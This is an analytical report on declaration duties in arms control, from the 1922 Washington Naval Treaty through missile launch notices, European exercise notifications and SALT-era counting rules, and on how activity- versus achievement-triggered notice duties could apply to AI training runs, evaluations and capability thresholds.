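# Activity-triggered and achievement-triggered declaration duties in arms control and AI

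## What can trigger a duty to declare

A declaration duty is an obligation to give stated information to another party or to an authority once a defined condition is met. Arms control, the agreements by which states limit their weapons or make their military conduct more predictable, includes many such duties. Since 2023, governments have begun to write similar ones for companies that develop artificial intelligence. What triggers these duties varies considerably. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a strategic ballistic missile, and *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) describes it as still in operation. Neither government has to tell the other that its scientists have learned to build a better warhead, and no general rule requires other states to announce this either.

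It is hard to prove that no rule exists, but the nearest candidates fall well short of one. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The obligation therefore applies at about the time a new capability appears, in peacetime as well as in war. But Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) explain in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* that a state has no obligation to publish the substance of its review or share it with other states, although it must share its review procedures. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, links this secrecy to the wish to keep a military advantage.

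The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leaves a similar gap. States without nuclear weapons must place their nuclear activities under international safeguards, but *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (Hartwell, 2026) finds no comparable mechanism for assessing the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed. Those five do submit reports on disarmament. Their 2022 reports shared a common structure, but some contained figures while others were largely policy statements.

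### Four kinds of trigger

An activity trigger is a condition that a party meets by doing or planning something, such as launching a missile, starting construction or training an AI model. For example, under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each calendar year. The duty arises from the planned exercise, whether the bombers are new or have been flown for thirty years.

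An achievement trigger is a condition that a party meets by newly attaining a capability, whatever activity produced it. A duty to announce a better warhead would have an achievement trigger. Working examples are rare, but the United States Code contains one, *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* (2010). Anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using atomic energy, or the special nuclear material on which it depends, must send the federal government a complete description, unless a timely patent application already contains one. A large laboratory and a lone physicist owe the same report, however they made the discovery. The law is a limited model for treaties because it binds persons rather than states, and because the report goes to the inventor's own government, which must ordinarily keep it confidential, so rivals learn nothing from it.

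A status declaration states what a party already holds and is due on a fixed date. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) lists submitting a declaration among the positive duties under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A new member has 30 days from the treaty's entry into force for it to state, among other things, whether it has ever owned nuclear weapons. Status declarations are easy to confuse with achievement-triggered notices because both concern what a state can do, but the due date of a status declaration depends only on the calendar. Repetition blurs this distinction somewhat. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, relied on inspections and data exchanges, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts. Comparing two successive declarations shows what has changed, so a repeated status duty can reveal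 some of what an achievement duty would. However, a change may go unreported for as long as the interval between declarations, and the declarations cover only the items that the parties agreed to list.

An incident trigger arises when something goes wrong, such as an accident, a breach, or an action by an AI system that nobody authorised. Alberque and colleagues describe an early example in the US-Soviet Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, which requires each side to notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. The agreement also contains an activity trigger, since each side must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. Because one treaty can contain several kinds of duty, the labels apply to individual duties rather than whole agreements.

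### Four questions for classifying a duty

Legal texts seldom announce which kind of trigger they contain. Four questions usually settle it.

The clause that sets the deadline usually identifies the fact that triggers the duty. Notice of a missile launch is due 24 hours before the launch. An atomic invention must be reported within 180 days of the inventor first discovering, or first having reason to believe, that it is useful. Small changes in wording can change when a declaration is due. Before 1961, American inventors had 90 days from completing the invention or 90 days from learning of its usefulness, whichever ended later. Congress then removed completion from the clause and doubled the other period to 180 days, so an inventor who recognised the usefulness early could no longer count from the day the work was finished.

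Triggers also differ in whether the declarer knows of the triggering fact beforehand. Missile launches are scheduled, so a government can give notice of the date. Accidents can't be announced in advance, which is why incident duties require notice immediately afterwards. Achievements are mostly like accidents in this respect, because a laboratory that schedules an experiment doesn't know whether it will succeed. A party may also have attained a capability without knowing it, because it never ran the test that would have shown it. A duty that depends on actual knowledge therefore falls most lightly on the parties that test least. The phrase "reason to believe" in the American statute narrows this loophole, but it leads to disputes about what a party should have noticed.

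Triggers differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Satellites detect the heat from a long-range missile, and radar can follow its flight. If a government launches without notice, the other side is likely to find out, and the missing notice is itself evidence of a breach. An improved warhead design, however, may exist only as a file on a closed network. A duty to report it would depend on the declarer's honesty or on inspections intrusive enough to find the file.

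Duties with the same trigger can convey very different amounts of information. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* contrasts launch notices with the warnings that the two navies issue under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Those warnings close an area of sea or sky because of a hazard but need not identify the hazard, so an intelligence analyst cannot tell from the text alone whether to expect a missile. A launch notice under the 1988 agreement removes that doubt, but it has to include only a date, a launch area and an impact area, and nothing about how well the missile performs.

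### Announcing a test, its result, or an expected result

Tests cause most of the difficulty in classifying these duties, because a test is an activity done to learn about a capability. A duty to announce a test is activity-triggered, since the party must give notice whether or not the weapon works.

An activity can trigger a duty to declare even when the notice helps the other side learn the outcome. START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, added to the contents of a flight-test notice, but the flight still triggered the duty. According to the U.S. Department of State, the testing side also had to specify the radio frequencies on which the missile would broadcast its telemetry (the measurements it sends back in flight) and whether the test would use encryption. These details affect whether a foreign listener can collect and read the data.

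Whether a duty to report a test's result is achievement-triggered depends on how the drafters frame it. One rule might require a state to report, within thirty days of every missile test, how close the warhead came to its target. Another might require a report only once a warhead has landed within a hundred metres of its target. Both rules yield information about accuracy, but only the second has an achievement trigger. Under the first, the test itself triggers the duty, so the state must also report failed tests, which the second rule would leave unreported.

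In practice, the two rules differ in what a rival can infer from a missing report. If every test requires a report and satellites have detected a test, a missing report is suspicious. Under the hundred-metre rule, a missing report could equally mean that the state has not reached that accuracy or that it has and is hiding the fact. But requiring a report of every test also obliges a state to reveal its failures, which its military may guard as closely as its successes.

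A duty to report an expected result lies between an activity duty and an achievement duty. Suppose a state must give notice once its engineers conclude that next year's missile will reach the hundred-metre mark. The notice concerns a capability, as with an achievement duty, but comes before the event, as with a launch. The duty is somewhat fragile because a belief triggers it. Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, and outsiders cannot observe an expectation, although budgets and internal memoranda may later reveal one. The duty's usefulness depends on how predictable the result is. Engineers scaling up a familiar design can often foresee what they will get, but researchers exploring something new often cannot.

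### Training runs, evaluations and capability thresholds

The same distinctions apply to AI. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends largely on numerical settings that a computer has adjusted by processing data. A training run is the computation that produces such a model or substantially changes it. For example, a developer might use thousands of specialised chips to process trillions of words over several months, producing a model that can converse and write software.

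Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. An invented but realistic case gives the scale. Let 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer can estimate all three numbers before the run begins, so training compute does well on the question of advance knowledge.

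An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In April 2026, for example, testers at the company Anthropic published an assessment of the cybersecurity capabilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or government must act or give notice. A developer might set one at the point where a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. An evaluation provides evidence about whether the model has reached the threshold, but it may miss an ability that the testers failed to draw out.

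A duty to announce a large training run or an upcoming evaluation is activity-triggered, while a duty to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold is achievement-triggered. One duty in the European Union's AI Act falls between the two. Under *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets a stated condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The condition is called "high-impact capabilities", but a model can be presumed to have them based on its training compute alone. *Recital 112*, an introductory paragraph of the Act published by Mishcon de Reya, explains that the deadline is early because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance.

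If the 100-day run above exceeds the Act's computation threshold, its planners may know this before training begins, and the two-week notice period can begin then. If the condition were a score on an evaluation, the developer might learn whether the model met it only after months of training, or later still. The duty is therefore closer in substance to an activity trigger than its wording suggests, because at that early stage the company can foresee how much computation it will use but not what the finished model will be able to do. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The company may add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers it associates with the most capable models.

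Arms control has mostly relied on activity triggers, which is a little surprising, since a government presumably cares more about what a rival can do than about the dates of its launches. The reasons negotiators so often settled for the dates now have practical importance for AI. They bear on whether notification about dangerous AI can rest on declared training runs and evaluations, or also needs a duty to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

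A duty to declare large training runs has some merit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, regards such a run as a reasonably visible industrial event that requires chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is complete. He also says that a rule about these runs would govern a warning indicator rather than capability itself. More efficient methods can produce greater ability from the same compute, and a finished model can gain new abilities without further training if its operator lets it compute for longer on each problem. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI fits poorly with the tradition of treaties on capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor. Their objection applies to both activity and achievement triggers, but it is probably stronger against achievement triggers, because parties must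 agree on how to define a capability before anyone can be required to declare having attained it.

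## 1922 to today: advance notice of warships, launches and exercises

### Warships, 1922 to 1938

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan agreed to limit their capital ships (essentially battleships) and aircraft carriers. Each power could replace old ships up to a total tonnage, but it had to tell the other four "promptly" the dates on which its government authorised a replacement, the keel was laid and the ship was completed (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). It also had to give the ship's length, beam, draught and standard displacement (roughly its weight when ready for sea but without fuel), first as planned and then as built.

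These are activity triggers, each tied to a stage of a construction project. Completion comes closest to an achievement, because a finished battleship lets a navy do something new, but the duty arose when the work ended, however well the ship performed. The notices covered tonnage, which the treaty rationed, but left out speed, armour and guns, although the treaty also limited guns to a calibre of 16 inches.

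The treaty required the United States to arrange a conference once it had been in force for eight years, to consider whether "possible technical and scientific developments" called for changes. In the meantime, no power had to tell the others about a technical advance.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), which Britain, France and the United States signed in London that March, relied much more on exchanging information. It limited individual ships, for example to 35,000 tons for a battleship, but not the total size of a fleet, and it devoted a whole part to advance notification. In the first four months of each year, every party had to send the others its building programme, with the number of ships in each category and the calibre of each ship's largest gun. It also had to send fifteen particulars of each ship, including designed speed, horsepower, guns, torpedo tubes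 and room for aircraft. It could not lay the keel until four months after every other party had received both the programme and the particulars. If it made an important change to the design before laying the keel, the four months began again.

The waiting period made the notice useful because a rival navy could learn of a planned ship and adjust its own programme before the builder laid the keel.

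Some of the particulars, such as designed speed, were forecasts of what the ship would be able to do. Within a month of completion, the builder had to send the same list for the finished ship, so the other parties could compare the forecast with the outcome. Activity-triggered notices can therefore carry a good deal of information about capability, and this treaty required that information even when a ship fell short of its design.

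However, the treaty did not provide for inspectors, so the accuracy of the particulars depended on the government that sent them. Germany, which accepted similar limits in a 1937 agreement with Britain, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, although its standard displacement was about 41,000 tons.

### Japan declines to say what it is building

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936, and it did not join the London treaty. A 1936 telegram in the U.S. Department of State's papers reports a Japanese explanation that the navy intended to keep its construction secret because publishing plans for future years would weaken national defence and drag the government into a ruinously expensive competition. According to the same telegram, foreign naval attachés were already discussing Japanese battleships of up to 50,000 tons.

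By early 1938 such reports had become "persistent and cumulative", the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1938). On 5 February Britain, France and the United States each asked Tokyo for explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. Each said it would otherwise resume its freedom of action. Britain asked for an answer by 20 February, in time for its naval estimates, and warned that it would treat silence as confirmation of the reports.

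Japan answered on 12 February. As Eden reported in Hansard two days later, it declined to give the information or the assurances, or to discuss future limits on tonnage and guns. It argued that information alone would do little for fair disarmament while no treaty limited the total size of fleets, and that it was illogical to infer that it was building oversized ships because it would not describe them.

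Japan had never accepted a duty to declare, so its refusal breached nothing, and a navy can have reasons for secrecy unrelated to the size of its ships. The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* (1938) accepted that Japan was within its rights, but predicted that Britain and the United States would assume the worst and lay down larger ships. It predicted that Japan would then have to build larger ships too, whether or not it had seriously intended to.

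The three powers also had a legal difficulty. Article 25 of the London treaty, the "escalator clause", let a party exceed the size limits if an outside power had authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them. According to a telegram in the U.S. Department of State's papers, France had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was doing so, and it urged the other two to consider what a first departure from the treaty would lead to. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, conceded on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but invoked the clause anyway, arguing that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security.

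This stretched the text of the treaty. Article 26 covered any other change of circumstances that affected a party's security, but it allowed departures only from the annual building programme, not from the limits on size. A government that wanted bigger battleships therefore needed Article 25, and to use it had to treat a missing answer as evidence of a ship. Britain did this openly, stating in its note that the refusal left no alternative but to regard the reports as substantially correct, according to the summary in the newspaper report *NAVY STRENGTH*.

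On 30 June 1938 the three governments raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. Alfred Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, told the Commons that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would itself stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day. Italy acceded to the three-power *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) in December.

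The powers had correctly inferred from the missing answer that Japan was exceeding the limit, but they could not tell by how much. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, with 18-inch guns and a standard displacement of well over 60,000 tons. A question in the Commons in February 1938 had put the rumoured ships at only 43,000 tons, and the new limit was set slightly above that. A truthful notice under the 1936 rules would have given the powers the ship's displacement and the size of its guns.

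The notification rules lasted longer than the limit on size. A party that used the escalator clause no longer had to wait four months, but it still had to send the particulars of each ship before laying the keel. The signatories had said in an additional protocol of 1936 that they hoped the notice system would continue after the treaty expired. The system ended when war broke out in 1939.

### Missile launches, 1971 to 2000

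Notices of missile launches have the narrower purpose of keeping a test from being mistaken for an attack. The two look much alike in the first minutes, and a long-range missile takes only about half an hour to reach its target. An agreement to give such notice is a confidence-building measure, which is an exchange of information or contact meant to prevent misreading without limiting any weapon.

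The United States and the Soviet Union took seventeen years to reach full coverage of missile launches. Their accidents agreement of 1971 required notice only of launches in the other side's direction. Alberque and colleagues report that Britain and France later made similar agreements with Moscow but left out the launch notice. The naval agreement of 1972 added hazard warnings three to five days ahead. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on strategic weapons that never came into force, would have required notice of multiple launches of intercontinental missiles and of single launches that went beyond national territory. The U.S. Department of State notes that it would not have covered single launches within a country's own territory or any launches from submarines.

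In 1982, President Reagan proposed advance notice of every strategic missile launch. The idea was tied for some years to the negotiations on what became START I, until the United States and the Soviet Union signed it as a separate six-article agreement in May 1988. The agreement requires 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notices travel between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments had agreed in 1987 to set up for this kind of message.

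The remaining articles limit what a side must disclose. A notice is valid for four days from the planned date, and a side need not report a cancellation or a postponement within those days. For a launch from a submarine, the notice need only name a sea or bay, or a quadrant covering about a quarter of an ocean, so it does not reveal the submarine's position. The notifying side must give coordinates for the impact area but may make that area as large as it likes. These details are just enough for the other side to match a launch to an announcement. If its sensors detect a missile rising from the announced area during the announced days, on course for the announced impact area, its officers have good reason to believe it is a test.

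The 1989 *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* has an even smaller scope. A side that holds three major exercises with heavy bombers in a year has to announce only one of them. Like the launch agreement, it has no end date, and either side can leave on 12 months' written notice.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier through diplomatic channels, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They saw a large multistage rocket rising from the Norwegian Sea region on a path that resembled the early flight of an American submarine-launched missile. The warning reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the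 portable terminal for authorising a nuclear strike, for the first time. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was moving away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen as planned.

Analysts still disagree about how dangerous this was. Yeltsin's account may have been partly for show, and no other sign of an attack accompanied the single rocket. Norway had given notice as it was supposed to, and the alarm arose because the notice stopped somewhere inside the Russian government. The 1988 agreement would not have helped, because Norway was not a party to it and a research rocket is not a strategic missile. A duty to notify works only if the notice reaches radar operators before the launch, and a treaty's text alone cannot guarantee that.

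The incident added to interest in a broader system, which the United States and Russia tried to build but did not finish. A memorandum of June 2000 planned a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians, supported by 62 more Russians, would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock, but the centre never opened. A second memorandum in December would have covered space launches and any ballistic missile whose range and peak altitude both exceeded 500 kilometres. Each side would have given notice between 24 hours and 30 days before a launch window and reported again within 48 hours after the launch. Alberque and colleagues attribute the failure to disputes over funding, liability, tax and, above all, American missile defence, which Russia opposed.

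### Launch notices between other states, and what still works

More than 140 states subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a political commitment rather than a treaty. Subscribers are to give advance notice of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, including the rocket's general class and the launch window, area and planned direction. The code sets no minimum notice period. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not subscribed, so the code does not cover several of the states whose launches most worry their neighbours.

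The United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, were slow to comply with the Hague Code of Conduct. The United States held back its notices while it waited for the joint centre with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was sending none. The United States began in 2010, partly to bring Russia back. Subscribing states share the notices only with each other, so Alberque and colleagues could not establish from open sources whether either country complies today.

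India and Pakistan signed their own agreement in October 2005. Each must notify the other at least 72 hours before the start of a five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The agreement also bars launch sites within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, and impacts within 75 kilometres of either. It has two fairly serious loopholes. It exempts cruise missiles, and it lets one window cover several launches, so a notice does not rule out an attack hidden among tests.

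The second loophole became apparent on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. India could not have given advance notice of an accident, but it also did not use its hotlines to explain, and it acknowledged the launch only two days later. Officials on each side have told Alberque that the other has failed to announce tests it should have. The agreement renews automatically unless one side gives notice of withdrawal.

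Russia and China agreed in 2009 to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and in December 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. China has no such agreement with the United States. It has long objected that notices would compromise its operational security and help American intelligence. It did voluntarily tell several countries, including the United States, before it fired an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, but this did not oblige it to give notice of later launches.

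South Korea's missile guidelines, an arrangement with its ally the United States, went further by requiring South Korea, from 2001, to announce every missile test beforehand and state the system's name and the test's number in its series. That number gives some indication of how far development has advanced. The two governments ended the restrictions in 2021, and it is not public whether the notices continue.

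The US-Russian agreements of 1988 and 1989 appear to be working in 2026, even though the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals expired in February. Russia said in October 2023 that it was still sending launch notices, and the State Department confirmed in April 2025 that both agreements remained in force independently of that treaty. Alberque and colleagues infer compliance since February 2026 from the fact that neither side has accused the other of a breach. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because most information about compliance is confidential.

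Russia also informed the United States in November 2024, shortly before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials classed the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, which the 1988 agreement does not cover. Russia had a strong interest in Washington not mistaking the target, and it seems to have valued the channel enough to use it for an attack on a third country.

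### Military exercises in Europe

Conventional armies pose a related problem, since an exercise can put tens of thousands of armed soldiers near a border, and they could then cross it. Thirty-five states from both sides of the Cold War agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to announce large manoeuvres voluntarily. A conference in Stockholm made the commitment firm in 1986. The Vienna Document of 1990 incorporated the Stockholm rules, and governments have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. All of these are political commitments without the legal force of a treaty.

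| Document | Notice due for | Lead time | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | At the host's discretion |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | From 17,000 troops |
| Vienna Document, since 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

Lower thresholds apply to parachute drops and landings from the sea, and the Vienna Document also sets thresholds for armoured vehicles and artillery. How well the troops perform does not affect whether a state must give notice. By 15 November, each state must send the others a calendar of the notifiable exercises it plans for the following year, much as the naval powers had to send annual programmes after 1936.

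The text leaves room for evasion because it exempts exercises that take the troops themselves by surprise from the 42-day notice requirement. The state need only give notice when the troops start to move. The exemption is sensible because armies need to test their readiness, but Russia held a surprise exercise of some 150,000 troops in February 2014, as its forces were taking control of Crimea.

The other weakness is that the threshold applies to each exercise separately, covering only forces "in the same exercise activity" under a single operational command. An army that holds four exercises at once, each with 8,900 troops and its own commander, has 35,600 soldiers in the field but does not have to give notice of any of the exercises.

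The best-known dispute over declared troop numbers concerns Zapad 2017, an exercise that Russia and Belarus held from 14 to 20 September 2017. They declared about 12,700 troops, 7,200 from Belarus and 5,500 from Russia. This was above the threshold for advance notice and about 300 below the threshold for inviting observers. NATO governments did not believe the figure. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, said that more than 100,000 troops would take part, and other officials gave estimates from about 60,000 upwards.

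Much of the gap came from what each side counted. Russia was running other exercises in the same weeks, from the Arctic to its southern districts, and treated them as separate events, while Western governments counted them all as one exercise. No agreed count exists, partly because there was no full observation under the Vienna Document. Belarus invited observers from neighbouring states to its part of the exercise, but they could not establish from there how many troops were active in Russia. The dispute shows that a state that controls how its activity is divided can largely decide whether the duty applies. However, the high Western figures may have been too high, and they do not prove that Russia broke the rules as written.

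In February 2022 Russia moved troops into Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve. The two governments said it was below the size at which the Vienna Document requires 42 days' notice, while NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, and on 24 February forces from the same deployment invaded Ukraine. The build-up was visible even without notice, since commercial satellites had photographed it for weeks. Ukraine had also formally asked Russia to explain its movements under a separate provision of the Vienna Document. Russia did not give a satisfactory answer, and the other states could do little about it.

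The Vienna Document is still formally in effect in 2026, but Russia has largely stopped carrying it out since the invasion of Ukraine. Parts of it are still practiced elsewhere. Belarus, for example, invited foreign observers to the Zapad 2025 exercise, and American officers attended.

### Demonstrating new types of equipment

The Vienna Document's duty to demonstrate new weapons is the closest thing in these agreements to an achievement trigger. When a state deploys a new type of major weapon or equipment system with its forces in Europe, it must arrange a demonstration for all the other participating states. The duty covers the kinds of equipment in the annual exchange of military data, such as tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters. It applies only to the first state to deploy the type.

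A state must hold the demonstration at the earliest opportunity and no later than one year after deployment begins. Successful prototypes, completed trials and stockpiles of finished vehicles do not trigger the duty. The duty also applies only to deployment within the zone, which covers Europe and parts of Central Asia but stops at the Urals in Russia, so a new tank that serves only in Siberia is exempt. Russia drove its T-14 tank across Red Square in 2015 and tested it for years afterwards, but neither the parade nor the tests required Russia to demonstrate the tank to foreign officers.

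A separate duty to supply technical data begins earlier. Each year, states exchange their plans for deploying major equipment. A state must supply data and photographs when a new type or version first appears in those plans, or at the latest when it first deploys the equipment. For a new tank, the data include its weight, the calibre of its gun, and whether it has night vision or can float. Other governments may therefore receive a description before the tank enters service, and see the vehicle itself up to a year after it does.

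Both duties have an activity trigger by the definitions used here, because they arise when a state fields equipment or plans to, regardless of the equipment's quality. A state must demonstrate a new tank even if it is worse than its predecessor, but probably need not demonstrate an old tank with much better ammunition, although that improvement may matter more to an opposing army. The word "new" brings the rule close to an achievement trigger, since the duty arises only when a type first enters service and not when the state adds more of that type.

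Waiting for deployment also makes the Vienna Document's rule workable, because other states then have some chance of checking compliance. Officers can see whether a regiment has received an unfamiliar vehicle, and the photographs in the data exchange help them decide whether it is a different type. The drawback is that the rule provides no early warning of new abilities. It also depends on agreement about when a modified vehicle becomes a new type, a question that became much harder when negotiators turned from tanks to missiles.

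## 1972 to 2019: treaties that judged a weapon by how it was tested

American and Soviet negotiators wanted to limit how many warheads a missile carried and how far it could fly. Neither side could see these capabilities by looking at the other's missiles, but each could observe the other's flight tests with radars, satellites and listening stations. The negotiators therefore wrote counting rules, which assign a capability to a weapon based on agreed outward evidence, such as how its type has been tested. For example, if a missile has once flown with six warheads, every missile of that type may count as carrying six.

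A counting rule fixes in advance what both sides will infer from a test, so they can notify each other of tests where they might otherwise have had to report what their weapons can do. The rule does not by itself require anyone to report anything.

### Air-defence radars and the "ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, because each side wanted to be sure that its own missiles could get through. It did not limit defences against aircraft, and the Soviet Union had thousands of anti-aircraft launchers. If Soviet engineers secretly upgraded those launchers and their radars to stop missiles as well, the treaty would do little to limit missile defences. Article VI therefore barred each party from giving other systems the capability to counter strategic missiles, and also from testing them "in an ABM mode", which the other side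 could watch for. Article II, reproduced in National Academies Press' *SALT I ABM Treaty*, used the same phrase in its definitions, so that an interceptor built for another purpose still counted as an ABM interceptor if it was of a type tested in that mode.

The treaty left the phrase undefined. In April 1972 the American delegation gave examples, such as flying an interceptor against a target on the trajectory of a strategic missile, or using a radar to measure such a target as it re-entered the atmosphere. The delegation exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation (recording how a test goes). Its statement was unilateral and did not bind the Soviet Union.

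In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence observed a radar of the SA-5, a Soviet high-altitude air-defence system, apparently tracking ballistic missiles. The United States raised the matter in 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. The Soviet Union replied that it had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty allowed it to use such radars for range safety and instrumentation. The tracking stopped soon afterwards. The observations fit either explanation, because a radar that follows a falling warhead gathers much the same data whether its crew wants to record the test or to learn how to guide an interceptor.

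The two governments agreed on a definition of "tested in an ABM mode" in 1978. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, a radar has been tested in this mode if, for instance, it has tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hit. The definition also covers target missiles that only imitate the path of a strategic missile. It exempts early-warning and space-tracking radars, and any radar whose field of view a missile merely happened to cross.

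The statement also dealt with the Soviet explanation of the SA-5 tracking. The parties agreed not to use air-defence radars to measure strategic missiles at test ranges, or to test air-defence and ABM components there at the same time. This was a sensible repair, because it banned the situation in which the parties would have to establish why a radar was switched on. The dispute continued, however. In 1985 the two governments tightened the rule on simultaneous operation, and that year the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably violated the ban, citing many occasions when both kinds of equipment had run together.

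A harder problem arose in the 1990s, when the United States developed defences against shorter-range ballistic missiles. These were legal, but a good one might also stop some strategic missiles. On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements in New York to distinguish these defences from strategic ones (collected in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties*, 1997). A defence whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second complied with the ABM Treaty as long as its owner never tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to defences with faster interceptors, but staying within them did not automatically settle whether the system was legal.

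An intercontinental missile's warhead arrives at roughly 7 kilometres a second, so the limits left a clear gap between permitted test targets and most strategic ones. But a defence tested at 5 kilometres a second might still work at 7. Its owner could calculate whether it would, or improve the system with better data from distant sensors, without flying a forbidden test. The agreements never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

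### Counting silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

By the mid-1970s both sides were putting several warheads on one missile, each able to strike a separate target. This arrangement is known as MIRV, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (a reentry vehicle is the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere). A satellite could photograph a silo but not the front end of the missile inside it. An American paper of November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, still listed MIRV verification among the unresolved issues.

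The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the SALT II text as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), counts a missile type as MIRVed if it has ever flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if it has also flown with one. If a launcher type has been developed and tested for launching such a missile, every launcher of that type counts as MIRVed, except those used for testing and training.

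The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, show how this worked in practice. Of about 180 silos, some held the RS-18, which had flown with six reentry vehicles, and others held an older missile with a single warhead. The silos looked much alike from above. Suppose 120 held the RS-18 and 60 held the older missile. Counting by type gives 180 MIRVed launchers, instead of the 120 that counting by contents would give. SALT II allowed each side 820 launchers for MIRVed land-based intercontinental missiles, so counting by type would leave the Soviet Union room for 640 elsewhere instead of 700.

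The Soviet Union accepted the higher count, and the treaty names the two areas and includes all of their launchers. This plainly overstated the number of Soviet launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. It also removed any reason under the treaty to keep single-warhead missiles in those silos, since they counted against the limit anyway. The parties agreed on a rule that would reduce overcounting in the future. Any launcher converted or built after the treaty took effect had to be recognizable from the outside as a launcher for one kind of missile or the other.

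SALT II also used tests to limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Neither side could fly or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had carried in a test by 1 May 1979. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven warheads but was deployed with no more than three, so the United States also promised not to deploy it with more than three. The drafters foresaw that a crew might rehearse releasing extra warheads without actually releasing them, so each manoeuvre to aim and release a warhead counted as a release even if no warhead came off.

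The treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. It counted a missile as new if it differed from those tested before May 1979 in number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than five per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can send towards its targets. The side testing the new missile had to give notice of the date of the first launch, and later of the twenty-fifth launch or the last one before deployment, whichever came first. After that, the design could no longer vary by more than five per cent. These duties have activity triggers, although their purpose was to establish a capability.

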